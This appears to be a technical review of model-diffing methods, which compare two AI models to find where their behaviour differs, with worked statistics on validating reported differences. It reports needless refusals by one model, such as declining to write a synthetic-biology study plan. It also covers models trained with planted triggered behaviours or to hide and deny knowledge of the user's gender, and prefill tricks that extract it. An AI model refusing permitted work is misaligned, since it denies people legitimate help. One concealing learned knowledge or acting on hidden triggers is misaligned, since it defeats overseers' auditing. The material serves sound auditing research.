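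The identity shows what the method could detect with unlimited data. Squaring a Gaussian kernel gives another Gaussian kernel with a narrower bandwidth, $\sigma/\sqrt2$. Gaussian kernels are characteristic, so the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are equal. So if the prompts match and both kernels are Gaussian, at least one eigenvalue is non-zero whenever the models' output embeddings differ on prompts that the embedding can tell apart. Lotfian and colleagues describe PromptSplit as a second-order method that doesn't aim to capture every higher-order difference. That caution applies to the few modes that people read, not to the full Gaussian spectrum.

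A plain inner product is a much weaker kernel than a Gaussian. Suppose each output embedding is a single number, and on every prompt A gives 1 while B gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. The square of the output is always 1, so the two covariance matrices are equal and every eigenvalue of their difference is zero. A Gaussian kernel would separate these models.

A difference that is detectable in principle can still be hard to find. *Statistical Depth Meets Machine Learning* (2021) expresses the MMD as a weighted distance between the Fourier transforms of two distributions, which break each distribution into waves from broad to fine. A Gaussian kernel gives every wave some weight, but very little to the finest ones. Small, detailed differences between embeddings therefore barely affect the MMD unless the bandwidth is narrow, and a narrow bandwidth leaves fewer similar pairs to average over.

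Squaring the eigenvalues also penalises rare differences further. The complete reversal on 1 per cent of prompts adds $2\times0.01^2=0.0002$ to the total, and the slight shift on half of them adds about 0.01, which is 50 times as much. Sampling noise adds something too. If two identical models each give one response to the same $n$ prompts, the expected total is

$$\frac2n(1-q),$$

where $q$ is the average squared similarity of two independent responses to the same prompt. With 1,000 prompts and $q=0.5$, that is 0.001, five times what the reversal contributes. The two become equal at 5,000 prompts.

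The separate eigenvalues can reveal such a reversal sooner than the total does. The reversal has one positive eigenvalue of 0.01, whereas noise from many small families is spread over many eigenvalues of at most about 0.001 each when $n=1{,}000$. But a single large family with variable answers, like the one that produced 0.016 by chance, is enough to push the reversal down the ranking.

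## Searching for new prompts on which the models differ

The spectral method may rank a rare difference too low, but at least the difference is somewhere in the ranking. If the prompt set contains no examples from the family concerned, no analysis of the responses can find it. Suppose a family makes up a share $p$ of ordinary use, and a researcher draws $n$ prompts at random. The chance that none of them belongs to the family is

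$$(1-p)^n,$$

and the chance that fewer than five do is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The table gives both chances for a family that makes up 0.1 per cent of use.

| Prompts drawn | Chance of none from the family | Chance of fewer than five |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 99.6% |
| 3,000 | 5.0% | 81.5% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 2.9% |

With 1,000 prompts, the number Kempf and colleagues used, a researcher has more than a one-in-three chance of drawing no examples of the family and will almost certainly draw at most four. Even four examples are weak evidence, because if chance alone decided which response looked more cautious, the same model would look more cautious in all four one time in eight.

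A family this small can still matter, because a service that answers a billion prompts will receive a million from it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) warns that a model may seem safe in a small trial and then give out dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. The researchers estimate how likely each test query is to produce a particular behaviour, then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities to larger numbers of queries. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. However, their method requires choosing the behaviour in advance, and in model diffing it is not yet known.

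Drawing more random prompts is inefficient, so several methods choose the prompts instead. An early one, *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024), takes a large pool of instructions and picks those on which two models' responses differ most. People then judge only those responses. This saves a lot of human effort, but it can't find differences on kinds of prompts that aren't in the pool.

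### Requests that force a choice

A pool is more useful if its prompts are likely to divide the models. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, built one from conflicts between values. They wanted to find gaps in model specifications, the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave, but their procedure also works as a way of comparing models:

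1. Start from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as diplomatic cooperation and national sovereignty. Draw 150,000 random pairs.
2. Have a language model write a request that sets the two values against each other. Then have it write two more versions, in each of which the user clearly leans towards one of the values, because neutral requests seldom push models to extremes.
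3. Send the requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.
4. For each request and each value, have Claude 4 Opus write a range of possible responses, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). Then have it match every real response to the closest point on this scale. Asking for a number directly gave inconsistent results.
5. Calculate how widely the models' scores are spread.

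In one request, a user asks for a paragraph telling the company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. A model could write the paragraph as asked, add a warning anyway or decline.

If $r_m^v$ is model $m$'s score for value $v$, the disagreement on request $t$ is the larger of two standard deviations,

$$D(t)=\max_{v\in\{v_1,v_2\}}\operatorname{SD}\bigl(r_1^v,\dots,r_{12}^v\bigr).$$

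Zhang and colleagues kept the requests with $D\ge1.5$, which requires at least two models' scores to differ by three or more points. With only two models, the standard deviation $D$ is half the gap between their scores, so the threshold is a gap of three points.

Of about 300,000 varied requests, more than 220,000 produced a clear disagreement between at least one pair of models, and more than 70,000 divided most of the models. The researchers then removed near-duplicates by repeatedly choosing the request whose embedding was furthest from those already chosen, giving extra weight to requests with more disagreement. Unlike k-means, this procedure tends to keep unusual requests.

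Such a pool can help locate a difference between models. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, had 9,245 disagreements after near-duplicates were removed. Many of those about biology came from needless refusals, including Opus's refusal to write a study plan for synthetic biology. Zhang and colleagues attribute these refusals mainly to a safety filter focused on biological risks, which Anthropic had deployed with Opus. This finding shows both how the models differ and on what kind of prompt, and a random sample of everyday chats would contain few prompts that could have revealed it.

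Disagreement also helped to find problems in OpenAI's specification. All five of the company's models broke the specification, or arguably did, on 1.1 per cent of random requests from the pool and on 5.1 per cent of requests on which those models disagreed. The three language models that judged compliance agreed only moderately, so the increase is more reliable than either percentage.

These figures don't measure how often the models disagree in normal use, because the researchers designed the requests to make the models disagree. Selecting requests by $D$ also favours those on which a model's own responses vary, so only fresh responses can confirm the difference, as with any family defined by responses.

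### CompCon: describe, generate, test, repeat

In the value-conflict study, all the requests were written before any responses were seen. CompCon, the method in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text to Image Models*, uses the results from each round of prompts to write the next. It compares two image generators, A and B, looking for something that appears more in A's pictures than in B's and for the kind of prompt that leads to this difference, and it describes both.

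The search begins with a vision-language model, which is a language model that can also read images, and a set of initial prompts:

1. Have both models draw three pictures for each of 50 prompts. For each prompt, put A's pictures above B's in a grid, and ask GPT-4o to list the visual attributes that are more common in the top row.
2. Check every proposed attribute, such as "flames", on the whole initial set with the score described below. Keep those that clearly distinguish the models, and merge duplicates.
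3. For each attribute, sort the initial prompts into diverging and non-diverging ones.
4. Show GPT-4o 25 prompts of each kind, and ask it to describe what the diverging prompts share and the others mostly lack.
5. Ask it to write 25 new prompts that fit the description. They must not mention the attribute, since a request for a burning house would produce flames from any competent model.
6. Draw the new pictures and find the share of new prompts that diverge. This share is the description's score.
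7. Add the new prompts to the two groups and return to step 4, giving priority to the newest ones. At the end, keep the description with the highest score.

CLIP decides whether a prompt diverges. Let $s_A$ be the similarity between the attribute's name and A's pictures for that prompt, and $s_B$ the similarity for B's. Then

$$z=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_A>\tau \text{ and } s_A-s_B>\delta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

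The first condition requires A's pictures to contain the attribute, and the second requires B's to contain noticeably less of it. The benchmark used $\tau=0.2$ and $\delta=0.05$. A prompt with similarities of 0.27 for A and 0.18 for B would therefore count as diverging, but one with 0.27 and 0.25 would not.

### Sixty planted differences

To test CompCon, the researchers created 60 differences using a single image generator, a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. For the pair "flames" and "anger, chaos, strong emotion", they generated one image from a prompt about anger and another from the same prompt with flames added, then treated the two images as the outputs of different models. Each difference had 50 such prompts. Another 200 random prompts, with two ordinary images each, served as distractors.

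GPT-4o scored the answers, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for something related and 0 otherwise. The TF-IDF baseline finds words that are common in one group of texts and rare in another. The LLM-only baseline gives GPT-4o the prompts and captions and asks it directly for the differences. CompCon's later rounds refine only the description of the prompts, so its attribute scores don't change between rounds.

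| Method | Attribute, top answer | Attribute, best of top five | Prompts, top answer | Prompts, best of top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-only | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| TF-IDF | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| VisDiff | 0.47 | 0.62 | – | – |
| CompCon, one round | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| CompCon, five rounds | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

CompCon is clearly better than the baselines. Its lead over VisDiff probably comes from using the images themselves, since captions omit small details. One planted difference was venetian blinds in small dining and living rooms. VisDiff returned "wooden floor", while CompCon found the blinds. CompCon's description of the prompts narrowed from indoor settings after one round to cosy, compact spaces after five.

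But these scores are weaker evidence than they seem that CompCon can find rare families of prompts. The affected prompts made up 50 of the 250 in each test (20 per cent). Repeating the loop raised the top description score by only 0.05, so most of the success came from the first description. The second "model" was only a set of altered prompts, so it could not answer new prompts written during the search. The scores presumably came from the version of CompCon that instead retrieves existing prompts that fit a description.

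### Wet streets and flames

Comparing two real generators, PixArt-Alpha and SDXL-Lightning, gives better evidence for the loop. The initial prompts combined an art style, an adjective and a subject, as in "a painting of a sad cityscape". CompCon found that PixArt tends to draw wet streets when a prompt suggests loneliness or sadness in a city, and flames when a prompt suggests anger. For example, PixArt drew a wall of fire behind the performer for one prompt about an opera singer.

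The share of new prompts that diverged rose a lot between the first and last rounds:

| Attribute | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wet streets | 8% | 52% |
| Mandala patterns | 12% | 76% |
| Decay | 8% | 44% |

Each round had 25 prompts, so the figures for wet streets correspond to 2 and then 13 prompts, a rise too large to be due to chance. Early descriptions tended to focus on single words from the initial prompts, and later ones covered a broader theme.

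A description can still score highly without covering the whole family, because the score measures how often prompts that fit the description diverge and doesn't count diverging prompts that don't fit. If PixArt drew wet streets for every lonely city, the description "lonely nights in Paris" could score 100 per cent while missing nearly all of the diverging prompts. The instruction in step 4 to find what many diverging prompts share makes such narrow descriptions less likely, but the score doesn't penalise them.

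The description can also omit the real cause. In one case, PixArt drew menacing pictures when a prompt gave human feelings to an object. Most of the generated prompts were also alliterative, such as "horrified hamburger" and "nervous notebook", which the description didn't mention. Alliteration seems an unlikely cause, but ruling it out would require testing prompts without it.

CompCon's results also depend on the initial prompts. If a family of prompts makes up 0.1 per cent of use, a batch of 50 random prompts has about a 5 per cent chance of containing at least one of them. If no attribute from that family appears in the first pictures, the search has nothing to refine. In practice, abstract prompts led to differences about abstract ideas, while prompts about occupations led to more specific ones, such as SDXL-Lightning putting glasses on women in office jobs but not on men. The researchers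 therefore recommend starting with clear prompts from one domain. CLIP caused many of the remaining failures, for example by labelling a prompt as diverging although both pictures showed formal clothes.

### Agents that choose their own tests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team went further in 2026 and let a language model run the whole investigation. Its "diffing agents" compare two language models and decide for themselves what to ask. Each agent receives one seed prompt and has at most ten turns, in which it can:

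1. Send the seed prompt, then prompts from other areas, and request up to five responses per prompt from each model. The repeated responses show how much each model varies by itself.
2. Form a hypothesis that states both the difference and when it occurs.
3. Try the hypothesis on new prompts, including borderline cases and ones that might contradict it.
4. Run some final checks, then report the difference or report that it found none.

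The agent sees the models' responses but not their hidden reasoning. Its instructions tell it to assume that the models are identical until the evidence says otherwise. (It seldom reported differences between two copies of one model.)

The team ran the agent from 50 seed prompts written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, such as a request for a haiku about a rainy Monday. Each run reports at most one difference, so a comparison produces up to 50 differences. Gemini then chose the three most interesting for each pair of models. The table shows some of them.

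| Models | Prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Requests for a fast Fibonacci function, with no method specified | 2.5 Pro used matrix exponentiation and 3 Pro used a method called fast doubling |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Requests for help with weapons or severe violence | Both refused, but 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines although nobody had mentioned self-harm |
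| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash | Requests for a story about a "brave" member of some profession | 3 Flash wrote only male heroes and often named them Elias Thorne, while 2.5 Flash varied both |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash | Python code with a missing indentation | 3 Flash found the error, while 2.5 Flash read two lines as one and saw no bug |

These differences are much narrower than the changes in headings and tables that Kempf and colleagues found with their fixed prompts. A random sample of 1,000 chats might contain no request for a fast Fibonacci function, but an agent that notices the difference once can ask for the function repeatedly. The findings passed the team's spot checks, but they are a selection of the most interesting ones and don't show how reliable the rest are.

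### What changed, and when

To measure how well the agents locate a difference, the team made one version of a model reply in French, avoid the letter "e" or use British English only when a prompt met a trigger condition. The model received the extra instruction only after another language model had confirmed that the prompt met the condition, because leaving the instruction in place all the time could have changed other responses too.

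| Trigger: the prompt… | Seed prompts that meet it, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| is in English | 50 |
| has fewer than 30 words | 50 |
| gives a direct command | 34 |
| contains a number or digit | 22 |
| puts specific text in quotation marks | 6 |
| mentions an animal | 4 |
| contains spelling errors | 0 |

A finding earned 0.5 for the right trigger and 0.5 for the right behaviour. A trigger or behaviour that was correct but too narrow, such as "mentions a cat" instead of "mentions an animal", earned 0.25. In one comparison, the agent reported that one model replied in French to English prompts shorter than about 175 characters. The planted trigger was a prompt of fewer than 30 words, which is close enough for full marks.

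The agents often solved these problems fully or partly, but they were much better at identifying the changed behaviour than at the problem of location, which here means identifying what triggers that behaviour.

The trigger is harder to identify than the behaviour, as the seed prompt "Suggest 10 cute and funny names for a pet hedgehog" shows. If one model answers in French, a single response reveals the behaviour. But the prompt is in English, short and a command, and it contains a number and an animal, so it meets five of the seven trigger conditions. To tell them apart, the agent has to change one property at a time, for example by removing the number, asking about a boat instead of a hedgehog, or writing a much longer request. Each test uses up some of the ten turns, and the real trigger may be a property that the agent never tests.

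The team cautions that the gap might only reflect the triggers and behaviours it chose. This is reasonable, since French is unusually easy to spot. However, the same problem appears in one of the team's examples with a subtler behaviour, where the planted model changed its Python indentation only when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent correctly reported that one model indented by two spaces and the other by four, but it described this as a general difference in Python code. It scored 0.5 for the behaviour and nothing for the trigger.

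That example came from a test of whether a second model helps at all. The team gave a nearly identical agent only the altered model and asked it to find anything unusual. Since a single-model audit would often notice a sudden switch to French, the team planted subtler changes:

- the opposite indentation in Python code
- the opposite convention for typesetting mathematics
- responses about 10 per cent longer than normal

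Agents with access to both models almost always did better than agents with access to only one. In the indentation test, the single-model agent reported that the model reused a few names in its stories, calling dogs and cats Barnaby. This may well be true, but two-space indentation doesn't look unusual until you see another model use four. CompCon found a similar contrast when it ran OpenBias, a method for auditing one image generator, on the same prompts. OpenBias found age and gender biases but not the wet streets, the flames or the glasses.

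An agent that can write its own prompts may still miss the ones on which the models differ. Kocher, West and colleagues point out in *Diff Mining* (2026) that automated audits still depend on finding good scenarios to test, which is hard when a behaviour is subtle and depends on context. For instance, none of the 50 seeds contained a spelling error, so an agent could discover that trigger only by deliberately making one. When the planted behaviour was British English, one agent missed both parts and instead reported a difference in how the models answered "Are you Gemini?"

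### The model that assumed its user was a woman

Both a fixed prompt set and the agents failed on the same model organism, the one trained to assume that its user is female. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made it from Gemma 2 9B to study whether an auditor can extract information that a model has learned but doesn't disclose when asked. They trained it on 500 first-person questions about subjects such as health and lifestyle, with answers that suited a woman. Other examples trained it to deny knowing the user's gender. They also mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat data, so that the training wouldn't leave an unrealistically obvious trace in the model's activations.

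On new two-choice questions where the right answer depends on gender, the original model performed at about chance. The trained model performed about as well as the original did with the user's gender stated in the prompt.

Neither of Kempf and colleagues' two methods found a difference involving gender, but both found other differences. The description-based method found that the trained model gave shorter responses, a hypothesis with an accuracy of 97.3 per cent and a frequency of 83 per cent. It also found that the model repeated itself and invented facts more often. Google DeepMind's agents also reported shorter responses, less formatting and fewer reminders that the user was talking to an AI. Since two quite different methods agree on the shorter responses, that side effect is almost certainly real.

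Kempf and colleagues first confirmed that the model assumes the user is a woman when asked what to wear to a wedding. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how likely each of their 1,000 prompts was to bring out this assumption. Only 57 rated highly. For each of these they collected 200 responses from both models, and a judge found that fewer than 7 per cent assumed a female user. The models' rates didn't differ significantly, and the original's was in fact slightly higher. A larger test, with 513 promising prompts drawn from nearly 20,000, gave the same result.

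They conclude that the assumption hardly appears in responses to such prompts, so no method could have found it there. The judging was also unreliable. Of two responses containing the phrase "especially for women", the same judge counted one as making an assumption about the user and the other as neutral.

The rare-family calculation therefore explains only part of this failure. Fifty-seven prompts would have been enough to reveal a strong difference, but most were the wrong kind. One asked for a guidebook article on staying safe in Morocco, and 30 per cent of the trained model's responses to it assumed the reader was a woman. A guidebook is for any reader, whereas the training questions were about the user personally and couldn't be answered well without knowing or assuming the user's gender. The models probably differ on a much narrower family of prompts than "prompts where gender might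 matter".

This explanation doesn't apply to the agents, because they could have asked about weddings themselves. One of their seeds even asked the model to make fun of the user's outfit. Google DeepMind's team blames the model organism. It thinks training leaves such models slightly damaged in many ways, some of them more noticeable than the intended behaviour.

That criticism of the test is fair, but the result still shows a weakness in the agents. Each run ends with a single difference, and short, plain responses appear on almost any prompt, so a lot of runs can stop before they reach something rarer. Real releases also differ in obvious ways. Giving the agent a list of known differences and asking for others could help, though Pope and colleagues lost some valid findings when they used a similar instruction.

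An auditor who knows what to look for has a much easier task. Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor that the model had information about the user's gender, and asked only which gender it was. Across their experiments, one of the most effective techniques was to begin the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue, which requires no access to activations. In model diffing, the auditor would first have to discover that gender was the thing to ask about.

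Access to the models' token scores can help narrow the search for prompts. The method in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, as Kocher and colleagues describe it, exaggerates the difference between two models' scores while generating text, so that rare behaviours learned in training appear more often. Kocher and colleagues' own method, Diff Mining, runs both models on ordinary web text and counts which tokens the trained model favours more than the original does. A model trained on false facts about cake baking favours words such as "cake" and "culinary" even in unrelated passages. These words suggest which prompts to try, though they don't show which prompts produce the behaviour. An agent given such a list guessed the subject of the training better than one without it.

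## Checking a reported difference

A cluster, a mode of disagreement or an agent's report may reflect a real difference, a chance pattern, or a real difference that has been described wrongly. The quickest first check is to read the examples that contribute most to it, and every method produces some number that can be used to find them.

| Method | Number that ranks the examples | What a high value means |
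|---|---|---|
| PromptSplit | Squared projection on the mode | The prompt and output together fit the pattern |
| Prompt clusters with tested descriptions | Scorer's rating from 0 to 100 | The response fits the description of model A |
| Grouped descriptions | Judge's verdict of 1, 0 or −1 | The named model's response shows the behaviour more |
| SAE features | Highest activation in the response | At least one token strongly activates the feature |
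| CompCon | Gap in CLIP similarity | A's pictures contain more of the attribute than B's |

Some of these numbers don't measure a difference. A high feature activation shows that one response has the property, but the other model's response to the same prompt may have it too. The same goes for a high attribution in PromptSplit. If the verdict can only be 1, 0 or −1, hundreds of examples will tie at 1. A researcher can draw at random from the tied examples, or judge each pair several times and rank by the average.

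### From the top of the list to a description

A sensible check has six steps:

1. Read the 20 or so top examples, each beside the other model's response to the same prompt.
2. Send those prompts to both models again, several times each.
3. Read a random sample of prompts from the family, whatever their attribution.
4. Read a contrast set of prompts with low attribution.
5. Write a description of what differs and on which prompts, precise enough for a stranger to apply.
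6. Test the description on fresh prompts.

The comparison of Qwen 3 with Gemma 3 by Lotfian and colleagues is a good example to practise on. Qwen answered "Morgan Freeman" to all four published questions about actors. On these questions, the models differed in how much they repeated answers, but not in accuracy.

The mode about US presidents partly resembles the one about actors, but here the models also differ in accuracy, which the actor questions didn't suggest. Qwen answered "Franklin D. Roosevelt" to three of the four questions, including one about the first president who wasn't a military veteran. It answered "George Washington" when asked for the second president. Gemma correctly answered "John Adams" to both the veteran question and the second-president question.

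The published lists show only one answer per question, so readers can't tell whether Qwen names Morgan Freeman every time someone asks about Nell Jones in *NCIS: Los Angeles* or did so once by chance. Generating ten new answers to each question would settle this with little effort.

### Why the top examples aren't enough

The method puts these examples at the top because they are extreme, and some are extreme by chance. Suppose A and B are identical and each includes a table in half of its responses. A researcher collects ten responses from each model to each of 1,000 prompts and ranks the prompts by the gap between the two models' rates. The average gap on the top ten prompts will be about 57 percentage points. In new responses to the same ten prompts, it would be around zero, which is why resampling comes early in the procedure.

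The top of the list also doesn't show how common the pattern is. Suppose the prompt set contains 1,000 questions about actors. The top four examples may all have the answer "Morgan Freeman" whether Qwen gives that answer to 950 of the questions or only 50. A random sample of 40 questions would distinguish the two cases, since it would contain about 38 such answers in the first and about two in the second.

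Readers can also find a theme in almost any list. The actor and president modes together suggest that Qwen falls back on a famous name of the right kind when it doesn't know the answer. This may be true, but it should then also hold for novelists and footballers, and none of the eight published questions is about either. The theory needs its own test, separate from the narrower claim that Qwen says "Morgan Freeman" more often than Gemma when asked who played a role.

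Language models are prone to the same mistake. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents look for weaknesses in image models. The image models were given half of a pattern and asked to complete its mirror image. One agent, which logged every attempt, concluded that gpt-image-2 fell below 90 per cent accuracy on Chinese characters because it struggled with complex strokes. On 100 fresh attempts, the model succeeded 95 times. The agent had probably seen a few failures and supplied a plausible reason for them. Testing did confirm another reported weakness, on several symbols stacked in a column, where the model succeeded on only 70 of 100 attempts.

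A contrast set helps to expose a theme that is too broad. Lotfian's team didn't publish one for Qwen and Gemma, but it did for Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, using a mode with a low eigenvalue. The two models agreed on four of the five questions. Both said that *Happy Feet* is about penguins, that Surtur is the Norse god of fire, that catalase acts on hydrogen peroxide, and that the Court of the Lions dates from about 1185. They disagreed on the fifth, the soap opera question mentioned earlier, which is about who played a role, like several questions in the top mode for the same pair. Either "questions about who played a role" is too broad a description of the top mode, or the attribution scores miss some of the disagreement.

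A low-eigenvalue set contains patterns that both models produce about equally often, whereas a low-attribution set for the actor mode contains questions that don't fit that mode. The models may still disagree on those questions, as they do about presidents. The most useful contrasts are questions that almost fit the mode. For the actor mode, these could be questions about a film's director or release date, which would show whether the pattern belongs to films in general or only to casting. The labelling step for SAE features already includes a contrast set, the passages that don't activate the feature.

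### Comparing a model with itself

A researcher can compare a model with itself to find out how large a difference chance alone can produce. They collect two independent sets of responses from A to the same prompts, treat them as if they came from two models, and run the whole method, including any clustering and judging. Any difference the method reports is a false positive. The check is worth repeating for B, whose responses may vary more.

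Another version of the test reuses the responses already collected, so it needs no new ones. For each prompt, it swaps A's response with B's with probability 1/2. If the models are identical, the swapped data are as likely as the original data. The test repeats this 999 times, each time recording the largest eigenvalue, or whatever number the method ranks by. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme when no difference exists. If nine of the 999 shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(9+1)/(999+1) = 0.01$.

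Google DeepMind ran the identical-model control on its diffing agents and describes the rate of false reports as low. The team expects the rate would fall substantially if separate agents handled the search and the final test, much as a second programmer reviews code. That seems likely to help, since an agent that has spent several turns building a case for a hypothesis is a poor judge of it.

The agents' instructions rightly warn them about small samples. An agent sees at most five responses per model in a batch. If a trait appears in half of all responses from each model, the chance that all five of one model's responses have it and none of the other's do is 1 in 512. But an agent reading for anything unusual is in effect checking many traits at once. With 100 independent traits of this kind, the chance of at least one such split is about 18 per cent.

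This control measures false alarms from noise. It can't catch a wrong description of a real difference, because identical models have no difference to misdescribe. The agent that reported a general change in Python indentation, when the change happened only on prompts that mentioned an animal, would have passed this control.

### Does the difference hold up on the other half?

Another check is to split the prompts randomly into two halves, run the method on each, and see whether the same differences appear. For a spectral method, a stricter check is to find the mode using one half and measure it on the other.

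The largest eigenvalue is the maximum of $v^\top \Lambda v$ over all directions $v$ of length 1. The search for the best direction also picks up whatever luck happened to favour, so the largest eigenvalue is too high on average. To remove this bias, find $v$ on the first half and keep it fixed. On the second half, with one response per model and $\eta=1$, compute for each prompt

$$d_i = \alpha_v(t_i,x_i) - \alpha_v(t_i,y_i),$$

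the attribution of A's pair minus that of B's. The average of the $d_i$ estimates the strength of the mode without the bias, and their spread gives an error bar. In the earlier example of two identical models, where luck alone gave an eigenvalue of about 0.016, this average would be zero apart from fresh noise.

A mode may be real even if it isn't found in both halves. If two real modes have nearly equal eigenvalues, each half may give a different mixture of them. The fixed-direction test avoids this problem because it doesn't require matching two lists of modes.

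How stable a result is across runs also depends on the measure. Pope and colleagues repeated their case studies three times, and the choice of run explained only 0.02 per cent of the variation in the AUCs. The number of hypotheses that passed sometimes varied much more. For the model with edited facts, it averaged 41 on the Persona prompts with a standard deviation of 12, probably because many hypotheses were close to the threshold and small changes in their scores moved them across it. The overall size of a difference may therefore be more reliable than the exact list of hypotheses that passed.

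### When the judge is wrong

Suppose a judge recognises a share $s$ of the responses that have a trait and wrongly marks a share $f$ of those that don't. If the true rate is $a$, the judge will report

$$sa + f(1-a) = f + (s-f)\,a.$$

When $s$ and $f$ are the same for both models, the constant term $f$ cancels when one measured rate is subtracted from the other, leaving the true gap multiplied by $s-f$. With $s=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, a true gap of 20 points appears as 16. Such a judge understates differences, so some real ones will be missed, but it does not create false ones.

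A judge's errors are dangerous when they depend on the model. If neither model ever gives legal advice, but the judge wrongly marks 5 per cent of A's responses, which are short, and 15 per cent of B's, which are long, as legal advice, it will report a 10-point gap that doesn't exist. The gap will reappear on fresh prompts and in both halves of the data. Comparing A with itself won't reveal the problem either, because both sets of responses have the same error rate. Hiding the models' names is still worthwhile because it prevents prior information about the models from affecting the judge's decisions, but it doesn't hide length or style.

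To detect this kind of error, people can label a random sample of each model's responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The researcher then calculates $s$ and $f$ separately for A and B, because overall agreement across both models could be high even when the error is present.

People disagree too, so the judge's score needs a human benchmark. Pope's team drew 60 hypotheses from its persona experiment, half of which the judge had matched to the planted persona, and had two team members label them independently. Raw agreement was between 77 and 83 per cent for every pairing, but guessing would give about 50 per cent on such a balanced sample. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was 0.67 between the judge and one person, 0.53 between the judge and the other, and 0.55 between the two people. All three agreed on 41 of the 60 hypotheses. The judge was about as good as a person,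 but whether a hypothesis "matches" a persona was itself a vague question.

### Counting instead of judging

For some traits, a short program can replace the judge. It can count tables, words, French responses or the string "Morgan Freeman", and it makes the same decision every time. It can still make mistakes, such as missing a table that a model drew with spaces, but these are easy to find by reading a few cases.

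Since both models answer the same prompts, the right comparison is within prompts. McNemar's test ignores every prompt on which both models show the trait or neither does, and asks whether the remaining prompts split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Suppose that on 200 fresh questions about actors, only Qwen says "Morgan Freeman" on nine and only Gemma does on one. The chance of nine or more heads in ten tosses is

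$$\frac{10+1}{2^{10}} \approx 0.011.$$

That would be fairly good evidence for a single claim that the researcher had written down in advance.

### Fifty families, two or three false alarms

A p-value is much weaker evidence of a difference if it is the smallest of many than if it comes from a single test. Testing 50 prompt families at the 5 per cent level gives $50 \times 0.05 = 2.5$ false alarms on average when the models don't differ at all.

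The bluntest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 50 families, each p-value must then be at most 0.001. This limits the chance of even one false finding to 5 per cent, but it discards many real differences. Someone who wants a list of leads may accept a few false ones as long as most are real. The false discovery rate is the expected share of the reported findings that are false, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps it below a chosen level $q$:

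1. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $i$-th smallest with $iq/m$.
3. Find the largest $i$ at which the p-value is no higher than this threshold, and report that hypothesis and every one above it in the list.

The table applies this to ten prompt families with $q=0.05$.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below threshold? | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
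| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.038 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.035 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.200 | 0.040 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.450 | 0.045 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.810 | 0.050 | No | No |

With this procedure, the researcher reports five differences. The fourth family misses its threshold but is included because the fifth meets its own. The researcher would have reported seven without correction and only two with Bonferroni.

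The count $m$ must include every test, not just the promising ones. Suppose a researcher tests 50 families and writes up the three with p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. If $m=3$, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.033 and 0.05, and all three pass. If $m=50$, the thresholds are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, and none passes. If the researcher tries several wordings of a description and keeps the one with the best score, every wording counts as a test.

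Benjamini-Hochberg also needs the complete list of p-values, which isn't available while a search is still running. Pope and colleagues use this method for their final results. During a run, they use SAFFRON to decide which hypotheses count as already found. SAFFRON starts with a fixed allowance for errors and uses part of it on each new test.

### Evidence that allows another look

Search agents add another problem because they look at the results before deciding whether to collect more data. An agent that tests the same false hypothesis on five separate batches, and reports it if any batch gives a p-value below 0.05, will report it 23 per cent of the time.

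An e-value measures evidence and remains valid under this kind of repeated looking. It can't be negative, and it averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis (no effect) is true. One can think of it as the money held by someone who starts with 1 unit and bets against the null. For each prompt, a judge decides which model's response is more cautious. Each pick of B multiplies the money by 1.5, and each pick of A multiplies it by 0.5. If the models are equally cautious, the average multiplier is $(1.5+0.5)/2 = 1$, so the bet is fair.

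After nine verdicts for B and one for A, the bettor has

$$1.5^9 \times 0.5 \approx 19.2.$$

No strategy for when to stop can make a fair game profitable on average, so the total for a false hypothesis has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The researcher with a total of 19.2 can therefore test another prompt, and one more verdict for B would raise the total to 28.8.

P-values can also become e-values. Madras and colleagues use the formula

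$$E = \kappa\, p^{\kappa-1},$$

with $\kappa$ fixed in advance between 0 and 1. When the null is true and $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the average of $E$ is $\int_0^1 \kappa p^{\kappa-1}\,dp = 1$, as required. With $\kappa = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5. A second batch with the same p-value raises the total to $5 \times 5 = 25$. A single p-value of 0.01 gives only 5 and not 100, which is part of the price of being allowed to continue.

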